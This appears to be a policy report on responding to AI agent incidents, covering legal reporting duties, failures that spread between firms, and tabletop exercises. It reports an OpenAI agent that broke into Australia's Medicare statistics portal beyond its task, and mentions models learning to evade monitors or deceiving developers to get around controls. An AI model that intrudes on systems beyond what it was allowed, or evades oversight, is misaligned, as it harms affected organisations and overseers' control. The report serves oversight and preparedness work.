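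Rebuilding a compromised system during containment can wipe the evidence on it, so responders should cut off access first, then copy the evidence, then rebuild. Article 73 of the EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system under its own name, must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

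The guidance also calls for people to verify the key facts and for AI models from a different family than the one that misbehaved to cross-check them, presumably because related models may share blind spots. For the gloves, a clerk with the supplier's order history can check the facts more quickly.

Lawyers need to be involved before the event. The National Law Review commentary warns that preserving all this may conflict with a firm's retention schedules and its duty to minimise the personal data it keeps. It also suggests running investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, so that legal privilege can protect the reports. That is sensible for a firm, but it could leave a regulator without the after-action report. The regulator and the firm should agree beforehand that the firm will hand over a factual timeline, even if it withholds its lawyers' analysis.

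### Telling those affected: the Medicare portal

An operator following practice 8 notifies the organisations its agent compromised and shares timelines and transcripts with their responders. OpenAI had to do this in 2026 for Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), OpenAI had assigned an internal research model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament in November, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to Medicare's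 statistics portal. It got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, and it read internal files and created a small test file.

Information Age dates this to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gives the date as 18 June, which it still was in California. OpenAI found the activity on 11 August during a review of earlier runs, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

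| What was happening | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed | 18 June to 11 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI knew but had not told the agency | 11 August to 10 September | 30 days |
| OpenAI's email sat unread in a public inbox | 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours |
| Services Australia confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
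| The news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |
| Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details | By 22 September | 3 days more |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) cites the Guardian for the last date. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, and said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed it. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model reached patient records, and the Australian government says the portal is separate from the systems that hold personal information.

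Detection failed on both sides, but the delay in notification is more instructive because someone already knew by then. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short warning on 12 August would have let the agency close the hole four weeks earlier.

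Albanese also objected to the use of a public inbox. OpenAI had some excuse, since the agency had set up that address for outsiders to report security weaknesses. But staff checked it only once a day and, over a weekend, handled the message like any other tip-off. The email was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but later said the model had obtained some. Anyone relying on the email would have had little reason to change passwords.

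A test email could have revealed the agency's delays before the real incident. In such a test, an outsider, with the chief executive's consent, emails the agency's inbox at 2.42 on a Thursday morning to report that an AI model has entered the server. Evaluators record how long it takes for someone to read the email, for the head of security to hear of it, for the national cyber agency to hear of it, and for someone to phone the sender. In the real case, these happened after about a day and a half, four days, five days and twelve days. A developer can test its own side of the process by giving an employee the name of a foreign agency and timing how long it takes to reach a responsible official by phone.

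The Australian government set up a taskforce and commissioned a rapid review. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

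On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports plans for a new regulator, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that companies will have to report misbehaving models immediately. But Recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. Legislation is due in 2027. The government has not released the review's findings, so other agencies have to learn from the emails.

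### Which laws require a report

Notifying the victim and reporting to an authority are separate duties. Practice 9, on reporting to authorities, is to meet every legal obligation first and then voluntarily send details of the incident or near miss to the AI centres at NIST and the National Security Agency. The voluntary report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Practice 10 adds public disclosure, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

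The table lists the main legal duties and proposals as of December 2026. The last column shows whether an agent that exceeded its scope but harmed nobody would trigger a report.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | In force? | No harm, still a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market surveillance authority | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | Not in practice until December 2027 | No |
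| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident involving the model; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Yes | Usually not, though a break-in might count |
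| DORA, the EU's financial resilience regulation | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, to their supervisor | A major incident affecting computer systems that support critical services | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 after learning of it | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Yes | Only for some deception of the developer |
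| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly as in California | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | Broadly as in California |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and larger IT providers, to their regulator and the national cyber centre | An incident affecting their systems, with a significant impact or the likelihood of one | 24 hours for first notice, 72 for a full report | No | Only if a significant impact was likely |
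| Australia's recommendation 3 | AI companies, to a body not yet settled | Misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents caused by agents | Not set | No | Yes, as worded |

The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules that Article 73 depends on. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the deadlines for reporting incidents within a set number of days come from the voluntary code.

California's exception is the closest any current law comes to requiring reports of near misses. It applies when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The falsified records in the Hugging Face affair might qualify, depending on how the state interprets the risk condition. The Medicare intrusion probably would not, because it killed or injured no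 one and the agent got past an outside agency's controls, not OpenAI's.

None of these laws would require the hospital to report the glove incident. Other duties might cover a similar event. EU and UK data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach that is likely to put people at risk. UK financial firms must also tell their regulator about anything it would reasonably expect to be told. A financial supervisor could state in a letter, without a new law, that this includes an agent exceeding its payment limits. In the United States, a Senate bill would give the Pentagon's big AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

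An exercise should make firms work out these deadlines under time pressure. For example, a regulator could give a bank an event at 6 p.m. and ask for its first DORA notice. The four hours start when the bank classifies the event as major, so a bank that is slow to classify gains time, but only until the 24-hour limit. Evaluators should note who classified the event and whether that person knew about the 24-hour limit.

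### Should firms have to report near misses?

The US agencies want near-miss reports but leave them voluntary. One argument for this is that firms will be less candid if they expect a penalty, because they will report only what their lawyers approve. Aviation offers a precedent. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports about unsafe situations from American pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The programme now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

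NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is a set of workshop slides presenting the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by AI developers. It warns governments not to create information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, set deadlines too short for thorough analysis, or assume that a reporting mandate replaces the ability to respond. The Forum's funding gives it an interest in lighter duties, but the last point is plainly right. Services Australia, for example, received a report and still took twelve days to contact the sender.

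Supporters of a mandate reply that voluntary reporting penalises honesty, because a laboratory that publishes its near misses gets bad headlines that a quieter competitor avoids. The regulator also can't tell whether a firm that reports nothing has had no incidents or has chosen not to disclose them. Somani and colleagues want governments to consider mandatory reporting, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they would accept it for intrusions.

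The EU combines mandatory and voluntary reporting in aviation, which weakens aviation as a precedent for voluntary reporting. Airlines and crew must report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt, and may report anything else. The law limits how far those reports can be used to punish people for honest mistakes. Australia may take a similar approach, since HeadTopics says that companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties.

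The strongest objection to a broad reporting mandate is the volume of reports. The large bank in the detection example caught 18 out-of-scope actions a day. If each counted as a near miss, forty such banks would send 262,800 reports a year. At five minutes a report, reading them would occupy about 14 officials full time, and most would describe trivial incidents.

The better rule would require a firm to report individually any case in which an agent entered someone else's system, defeated a control or altered its own records, even if no harm followed. The firm could report other cases as quarterly totals, along with the number of tasks its agents completed. Those totals would start to provide the data for a failure rate, which nobody can calculate today. Regulators could easily answer the objection about deadlines by following DORA, which requires a short first notice, an update within 72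 hours and a final report within a further month.

### Finding the cause and deciding when to restart

The hospital, its software company, the model's developer and the supplier each hold part of the evidence. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted clear responsibilities across vendors. Without clear responsibilities, each company can examine its own part, find nothing wrong and close the case.

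Investigations also take longer than the people affected can wait. Google needed roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, according to the TechRadar executive. A firm should therefore never wait to learn the cause before issuing a warning. It can describe what it has seen, state what it doesn't yet know and make corrections later.

Restarting can wait for answers more easily. Gruetzemacher's reason for removing a threat before relaxing containment is that lifting the controls otherwise recreates the conditions that made them necessary. Practice 7 turns this into checks, and for the hospital they might read as follows:

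- IT has replaced every login the agent used, and the new ones cannot place orders.
- The agent's software and settings come from a copy that someone has verified, and the software company has fixed or reported any weakness the agent exploited.
- A harmless forbidden action, sent through the system that morning, set off the alarm, and the stop switch worked in a drill.
- Someone has replayed Friday's events in a test copy, and the new controls blocked the first order.
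- A named manager has signed a note of what remains unknown and why the hospital accepts it.

The tester should vary the product, supplier and trigger across replays, because a control that blocks "gloves, Friday, price rise" may miss masks on a Tuesday. Even if the software company reports 20 clean runs, the true failure rate could easily be one in 50. About 150 clean runs would make a rate that high unlikely, provided the test conditions resemble real work.

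An agent's misbehaviour is harder for developers to handle during training, because training changes the model in response to what it does. If developers penalise only the misbehaviour that a monitor catches, the model may learn to avoid the monitor. Under the guidance, developers should therefore have recovery procedures that neither reinforce the misbehaviour nor make it harder to detect.

Sometimes the right decision is never to restart a system. Australia has permanently switched off the Medicare portal and is moving its public data to the government's general data site, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*. That was possible because the data could be hosted elsewhere. A hospital can probably do without an agent that compares glove prices, but the care homes whose staff have forgotten how to order medicines can't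 do without theirs. If that agent is shut down, their regulator should expect to hear about it within hours.

### Complications to add to the exercise

An exercise can test what happens when two regulators both claim the lead. In the scenario, a pharmacy chain's agent has been sending customers' prescription histories to a delivery company. The data protection regulator tells the chain to stop the transfers at once, and the health regulator tells it to keep deliveries going. Evaluators time how long the chain waits for one consistent instruction. A workable default is for the regulator of the threatened service to coordinate for the first day, while each authority keeps its legal powers. Here the two regulators might agree that the chain should send only names and addresses. SANS asks whether firms have rehearsed two serious incidents in one week, and the organisers can add a second incident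 to test whether the coordinating authority has enough staff for both.

Time differences alone can make a developer abroad hard to reach. At 9 a.m. on Saturday in London, the health regulator needs to know whether the glove fault has appeared at other customers of a Californian developer. It is 1 a.m. there, the developer's website offers a support form, and the regulator has no power over the company. Players might go through the hospital's software company, whose contract may include an emergency number, or ask the national AI safety institute to use its contacts. With the developer's agreement, the organisers should have somebody make the call to check that a person with authority answers.

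To test whether players preserve evidence, the organisers have a technician offer to reinstall the agent's software at 7.10 p.m., before anyone has mentioned logs. If the players accept, the engineer tells them at 7.30 that this erased the only full record of the agent's actions. They then have to reconstruct the evening from the supplier's order history, the mailbox and bank records. Most teams will work out what the agent bought, but they may not be able to find out why it started buying. Evaluators record whether anyone asked what the reinstallation would delete.

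The last complication comes on Monday, when the software company says it has solved the problem by rewriting the agent's instructions but can't say what the problem was. The finance director wants the agent back by noon because two clerks are comparing prices by hand. Refusing outright is defensible, but good players look for a more limited restart. They could let the agent read public catalogues without any supplier login, have a clerk place the orders, and review the arrangement in a week. The regulator's players must decide what to do about the 39 other hospitals that use the same product and have never switched it off.

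## Testing failures that spread between firms

Thirty-nine other hospitals still run the agent that bought the gloves, and they could also be affected in two ways. The first hospital's 120 orders might empty the supplier's warehouse, leading the supplier's pricing software to raise the price of gloves and the other hospitals' agents to hurry to buy before it rises again. This is a cascade, a failure that spreads because other agents or systems act on the first one's output. Or all forty agents might run on the same underlying model and misread the same price announcement at 6 p.m. This is a shared-model failure, which can happen without anything passing between the hospitals.

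Suspending the first hospital's agent early enough prevents the cascade, because the surge of orders never reaches the supplier. It doesn't stop a shared-model failure, which continues until the developer, the software company or the hospitals stop the other agents. The regulator has to find out who received the faulty output in a cascade, but who else runs the model in a shared-model failure.

### How large a cascade gets

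A simple epidemic model gives a rough estimate of a cascade's size. Suppose each faulty action sets off R further faulty actions on average. Those set off R² more, which set off R³, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first action, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). An R of 0.8 gives a total of 5, and an R of 0.96 gives 25. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the cascade can grow until somebody intervenes or it runs out of systems to affect.

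R is the number of agents that read each faulty output multiplied by the chance that each one acts on it and passes the fault on. Suppose an agent at a credit-reference agency wrongly marks a business as insolvent. Eight other firms' agents read the entry, and each has a 10% chance of producing another faulty record, so R is 0.8. If four more firms connect their agents, R rises to 1.2 and the cascade may never die out by itself. Better checks that cut the chance to 5% at all twelve firms would reduce R to 0.6 and the expected total to 2.5 faulty records, including the first. A firm that connects a new agent has little reason to consider its effect on R, because its own chance of passing on a fault is the same 10% as everyone else's. Only an authority that oversees many of the firms is likely to notice that R is approaching 1.

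Chain lengths also vary widely around the average. With eight readers and a 10% chance each, 43% of faults would set off no others (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), so a minority of much longer chains accounts for most of the total. An authority that has seen several faults stop early shouldn't conclude that the next one will too.

R, the average number of faulty actions that follow directly from each false record, is hard to measure. Testers could put 50 false records into linked test copies of several firms' systems and count the faulty actions that follow directly. If they count 40, their estimate of R is 0.8, but with so few records the true value could be anywhere from about 0.56 to just over 1. The expected total for a cascade could then be anything from 2.3 upwards. With 1,000 false records, the range for R narrows to between 0.75 and 0.85, and the total to between 4 and 7. Such a test is more useful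 for comparing two controls than for predicting the size of a real cascade.

### Why shared models break the calculation

The formula assumes that every faulty action has the same R, regardless of the other actions. Agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, so R depends on the fault. Suppose R is 0.5 for nine faults in ten, but 3.5 for the tenth because it hits a weakness that all the agents share. The average is still 0.8, and the formula still gives a total of 5, but a fault that hits the shared weakness can spread without limit.

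Averages are just as misleading when the agents have no contact. Suppose each of the forty hospitals' agents has a 1% chance of buying gloves by mistake on any night. If the agents fail independently, the average is 0.4 failures a night, and ten or more will practically never fail on the same night. If they share a model and always fail together, the average is still 0.4, but all forty hospitals overspend on the same night about once every 100 nights. A regulator that tracked only the average couldn't tell the two cases apart until all forty agents failed together.

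The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of UK financial firms in October 2026 that gives some evidence of how much firms share suppliers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, the three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported. For cloud and computing services, the top three accounted for 79%. These figures count relationships, not agents, and two banks with the same supplier may use different versions of its model under different instructions.

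Most of these agents also have limited power to act. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within set restrictions and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to make trades or start payments, even counting planned systems. Only 105 firms answered the full survey, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), and the results describe only those firms. They still suggest that an authority starting now should first rehearse its response to shared errors in customer records or software code, and later its response to a crash caused by trading agents.

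Agents may also cause harm collectively even when each one stays within its scope. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, discussed this on 19 November. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) notes that agents acting as intended could speed up withdrawals from banks by responding to the same information in the same way. Suppose 300,000 people each let an agent keep £10,000 in whichever savings account pays best. If the bank offering that account cuts its rate one morning, £3 billion could leave by midday. A monitor that looks for out-of-scope actions would raise no alarm, because every agent would be acting within its scope.

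### The flash crash of May 2010

Trading programs have already caused serious trouble together while following their instructions. On 6 May 2010, according to a joint report by the SEC and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

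The futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the price steadied and began to recover. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares, a few of which sold for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. US prosecutors have since charged a London trader with manipulating the same futures market, including on that day, so people still argue over how much the fund's sale contributed to the fall.

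The trades from the fund's program increased the volume that determined its next sale. Testing that program alone, in a market that didn't react, would have revealed nothing wrong. For the same reason, a firm that has tested its own agent thoroughly may know little about how the agent will behave among other firms' agents.

### The Bank of England and its critics

The Bank of England's programme is the most complete attempt to test for such problems. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Bank and the finance ministry, criticised the Bank for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in financial services. It said the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority must run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks.

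Breeden rejected the criticism in her reply of 1 April. She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable, but didn't promise a separate test for AI. Bank staff were instead analysing a range of possible outcomes for AI investment and adoption, so that existing stress tests would cover them. They were also working with other countries' authorities on simulations of herding, in which many trading agents make the same trade at about the same time, deepening a fall in prices. Breeden added that this work might explore how to design agents' goals to take account of public policy.

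Adding AI to existing tests has some advantages. Firms already know how to take part, and a real crisis would probably combine AI with other problems, such as falling share prices. The Committee's approach, a dedicated test, would force firms to collect information they may not have, such as which of their agents can trade and which models those agents run on. A bank can do well in a broad test with ten components without finding that out.

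The simulations became a formal project on 4 June. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The partners are building a simulated market in which agents based on language models act as portfolio managers and decide how to divide money among investments. They will compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make decisions more or less alike. A poster for the project adds that they will examine how the agents amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour. The partners plan to deliver a working prototype and a report but have not published any results, so Logos has not yet shown whether such agents herd.

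### What the Bank has tested and what it plans

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. The record of the Committee's meeting says that firms should test whether agents keep to their objectives and limits "rather than assuming such alignment". The Committee also wants an assessment of whether system-wide safeguards are adequate, and rapid answers on who is liable when an agent acts wrongly.

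Most of the exercises concern other dangers. The first three rows of the table are based on Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), and the information on Project Logos comes from the sources above.

| Work | Status at the end of November 2026 | What it examines | Attackers, or agents beyond their scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry simulation by the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group | Done in October | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Neither, on the published description |
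| Exercise for financial authorities | Due in December | Coordination during simultaneous cyber incidents involving frontier AI | Mainly attackers |
| Cyber and operational resilience stress test | Planned for 2027 | How firms and the sector respond to a frontier AI scenario and restore services | Mainly attackers, though the scenario could include agents |
| Project Logos | Under way since June | Whether simulated portfolio managers make similar decisions | Neither: agents doing their assigned job, possibly too much alike |

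The Bank is also updating CBEST, its programme of simulated cyberattacks on financial firms, to match what attackers can now do. The emphasis on attackers is understandable, since 88% of firms responding to the October survey expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years, according to Business Quarter. But none of the four clearly tests what happens when a bank's own agent exceeds its scope and other firms act on the result, even though the Financial Policy Committee has named agents' unintended actions as a risk.

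The Bank can reasonably reply that a firm must restore its services whatever interrupted them. The Committee wants firms to be able to recover data from backups that nobody can alter, and to rebuild important systems from scratch. Bank staff and the industry are also working out the minimum payment and market activities that must continue through severe disruption. All of these measures would help if an agent deleted a bank's records.

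The recovery plan would help much less if an agent had been entering wrong records for six days. Every system would still be running, so nobody would start the plan, and the last six days' backups would contain the errors. Other firms would have acted on some of the records by then. The industry group could test this by repeating its cloud exercise with the same participants and a different fault. In the new version, a model update would cause agents at five banks to misclassify some customers without taking any service down.

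The Treasury Committee's request for a test of market shocks remains largely unmet. The cloud simulation and the 2027 stress test are about keeping services running, not about what happens to prices when many agents sell. The Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario, a type of exercise that examines how banks, funds and insurers affect one another in a crisis, may be a closer match. Turmoil caused by AI is one option for it, according to unnamed sources in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal, but the Bank hasn't decided. The current exercise, on private markets, includes AI as an investment that loses value, not as a trader.

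The Treasury Committee also asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let financial regulators oversee them directly. The government designated five more suppliers on 17 November. The Bank of England welcomed this in its record, but said the regime would only partly address some of the risks from frontier AI.

### The Financial Stability Board

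A model that fails in London may fail in Toronto and Frankfurt at the same time, so no national programme can fully cover a shared-model failure. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from the G20 countries, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. They cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management, according to Business Quarter.

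These practices mostly tell each institution how to manage its own AI. They should reduce R, because a firm that tests its agents and checks their inputs passes on fewer faults. They may do little about herding, since forty well-run funds can all sell on the same signal. An authority that adopts them could also ask each firm what its agent would do if its competitors' agents did the same thing.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) reports that AI is among the Financial Stability Board's priorities for 2027 and that the board is reviewing how it prepares for crises. A cross-border exercise on a shared model would fit both. Participants could start by deciding which authority would speak to the developer if it had to suspend a model used by banks in twelve countries, and who would tell the other eleven authorities.

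### Simulation or discussion

A simulation like Project Logos can produce behaviour that nobody in a meeting would have predicted. Researchers can run it a thousand times, varying the share of funds that use the same model from 10% to 90%, to see at what share the selling becomes severe. If the rule-based managers herd as much as those using language models, the language models aren't the main cause of the herding.

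A simulation can't show whether the authorities would recognise the problem or agree what to do. A discussion exercise can, but its organisers have to script the agents' behaviour. If the script has every fund selling within ten minutes, players learn how they would respond to that, but not whether it would happen.

Results from simulated agents also need careful interpretation. Real agents have different instructions, data and spending limits, and sometimes a person must approve the trade. A simulation will probably overstate herding if it gives fifty copies of a model identical instructions, and could understate it if it leaves out the tools and news feeds that real agents share. Replaying a past crisis may not be a fair test, because the model's training data may include accounts of how prices fell. Few firms may still use the tested model by the time the results are out.

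Published work on single agents can't show how failures spread between firms. *From prompts to payments* describes experiments in which an AI agent managed a bank's cash in a simulated payment system. The agent completed a series of tasks and referred unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person, which is encouraging. Its choices also fitted the usual logic of such systems, where a bank can save cash by waiting for incoming payments before sending its own. But if every bank's agent waits, no payments arrive, and testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this problem.

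The most promising approach is to combine the methods. In the Bank's first system-wide exercise, on the government bond market, firms reported what they would do in a shock, and the Bank used their combined answers to set the conditions for another round. People supplied those answers, but firms with trading agents could instead run the real agents on the scenario in a sealed test system and submit the trades the agents propose. The authority would add up the trades, estimate their effect on prices and send back the new prices. Three or four rounds might be enough to show whether the selling grows or fades, and officials could then discuss the result. If the selling takes 12 minutes and the authorities need 40 to arrange a call, they will have to agree their response beforehand, including whether they want a market-wide switch.

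### Testing whether anyone sees the pattern

Most authorities can't build a simulated market, but they can test whether reports of problems at separate firms reach somebody who will connect them. An exercise could start with a credit-reference agency's AI agent misreading a court list and marking 600 small businesses as insolvent. The organisers put a lender, a wholesaler and the regulator in separate rooms. The lender learns that its agent has cut several overdrafts, the wholesaler learns that its agent has started demanding payment in advance, and the regulator receives four complaints from shopkeepers.

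Evaluators time how long it takes for anyone to ask where the information came from, and then for someone to warn the firms that haven't noticed anything. Players may ask for records showing which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions. The Financial Policy Committee also wants firms to be able to establish these facts. At minute 40 the agency corrects its list. The lender's agent does not reread old entries, so the overdrafts stay cut unless a player thinks to check.

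A shared-model failure calls for a simpler drill. On an ordinary working day, the regulator emails forty firms, gives them four hours to say which model and version each of their agents uses, and then counts the answers. Financial firms in the UK must start reporting their important suppliers to the regulators in a common format from 18 March 2027, which will make it easier to identify firms with the same supplier. But a supplier's name doesn't reveal which version a firm uses, and a fault may affect only one version.

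The list becomes much more useful once firms report their near misses. In October the FCA confirmed that it will apply its current incident-reporting rules to serious failures of AI systems and to near misses, according to Legal 500. If three firms using the same version report the same near miss in a week, the regulator can look up the other firms using it and call them before their agents make the same mistake.

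## A worked exercise: a payment agent that pays twice

In this exercise, a payment company's agents send out £60,000 by mistake every six minutes, an amount the hospital's agent took 40 minutes to spend. The company is invented and its figures are illustrative, so an authority that uses the exercise should substitute figures from a firm it supervises.

The company pays refunds, invoices and wages for other businesses. Its 500 AI agents check each request and send the money, making 2,000 payments a minute in total. One Tuesday an update reaches 30 of the agents, which together make 6% of the payments. From 2 p.m. these 30 misread the message confirming a payment went through. They classify the payment as failed and send it again under a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. The 30 agents send 120 duplicate payments a minute, averaging £85 each.

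Banks have made similar mistakes without AI agents. *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day* (Harty, 2021) describes a scheduling fault at the bank's UK business that sent out 75,000 duplicate payments worth £130 million. The Hungarian bank OTP charged some customers twice for purchases they made on 29 October 2026, according to 444's *Duplán vontak le pénzt vásárlásoknál egyes OTP-s ügyfeleknél* (2026).

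### What a slow stop costs

The loss grows until the last duplicate has left:

Loss = duplicates per minute × average value × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes for the stop to take effect)

Each minute costs 120 × £85, or £10,200. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Detect | Decide | Take effect | Duplicates | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior staff must approve a stop | 25 min | 40 min | 10 min | 9,000 | £765,000 |
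| The company has authorised the stop in advance | 25 min | 0 min | 10 min | 4,200 | £357,000 |
| An automatic cap blocks repeats after 500 | None needed | None needed | Immediate | 500 | £42,500 |

On these figures, the company should speed up its decisions first. The 40 minutes of deciding cost £408,000, while halving the detection time would save £127,500. A firm that takes three days to notice the problem should start with detection instead, because a 40-minute debate would add less than 1% to its loss.

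Authorising a stop in advance means writing down who may order it and on what evidence, such as 50 repeated payments in ten minutes. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a similar policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios and the means to enforce them automatically. Saul argues that teams respond well because they prepared, not because they are faster. In this example, preparation also makes them faster by removing the 40-minute delay.

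The cap costs little but needs careful design. It sits in the gateway, the software that passes payments to the bank, and counts payments that match an earlier one in payee, amount and invoice number. Some repeats are genuine, as when a customer pays an invoice in two equal instalments. If three genuine repeats a minute are normal, a cap that never resets would reach 500 in under three hours on an ordinary day. A cap of 500 in any ten minutes would allow the usual 30 and still catch this fault in just over four minutes. The cap must also block payments, because if it only sent an alert and someone took ten minutes to stop the agents by hand, another 1,200 duplicates would go out and the loss would rise to £144,500.

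These are gross losses, before subtracting the money that some recipients will return. Santander had to work with recipients' banks to get its payments back. If the company recovers 80% of £765,000 but spends £12 in staff time on each of the 9,000 duplicates, it loses £153,000 in payments and £108,000 in staff time, or £261,000 in all.

### What stopping costs

Halting all 500 agents for six hours would delay 720,000 payments, worth £61.2 million. Halting only the 30 updated agents would delay 43,200 payments, worth about £3.7 million. Either halt would stop the duplicates, but the broader one would also delay 676,800 payments that had nothing wrong with them.

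The delay continues after the restart. If the agents can make at most 2,500 payments a minute, they can clear 500 delayed payments a minute on top of their normal work. A backlog of 720,000 would take 24 hours to clear, and one of 43,200 would take less than an hour and a half.

To choose the narrower stop, players need to know which agents have the update. The company should have a release record that lists every agent, its version and when it started using that version. Players also need a payment log that shows which agent made each payment, so they can check that the duplicates come only from updated agents. They can check a random sample of the duplicates instead of all of them. If one in 20 came from an agent without the update, a sample of 60 would include none of these only about 5% of the time.

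They must then be able to stop those 30 without stopping the rest. If all 500 agents share one login, revoking it stops them all, even if the list is accurate. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted firms to contain each agent according to its permissions. The company in this exercise gives every agent its own login but keeps no usable release record, so its players can't tell which logins to revoke.

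Players who lack the list can still stop all the agents briefly while someone compiles it. If that takes 20 minutes, letting the agents run in the meantime would produce 2,400 more duplicates, worth £204,000. Stopping them all would delay 37,600 payments by healthy agents for up to 20 minutes, plus the time to clear the queue. The brief stop is therefore cheaper unless each late payment costs someone more than about £5.40 on average. The average is probably lower than that for refunds, but it might be higher if many of the payments are house deposits due that afternoon.

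### Six injects

The players are the company's helpline supervisor, duty payments manager, duty engineer and head of operations, along with the regulator's duty officer. An engineer who knows the true cause answers technical questions.

| Time | Inject | Decision, and who should take it | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 p.m. | A baker rings because an £85 invoice has left her account twice. | Is anyone else affected? Helpline supervisor | Has someone search the payment log for repeats | Refunds her and closes the case |
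| 2.25 p.m. | The log shows 3,000 repeats since 2 p.m., worth £255,000. | Stop payments now, and by which agents? Duty payments manager | Asks which agents sent them, and stops all agents if nobody can say within five minutes | Calls a meeting to find the cause |
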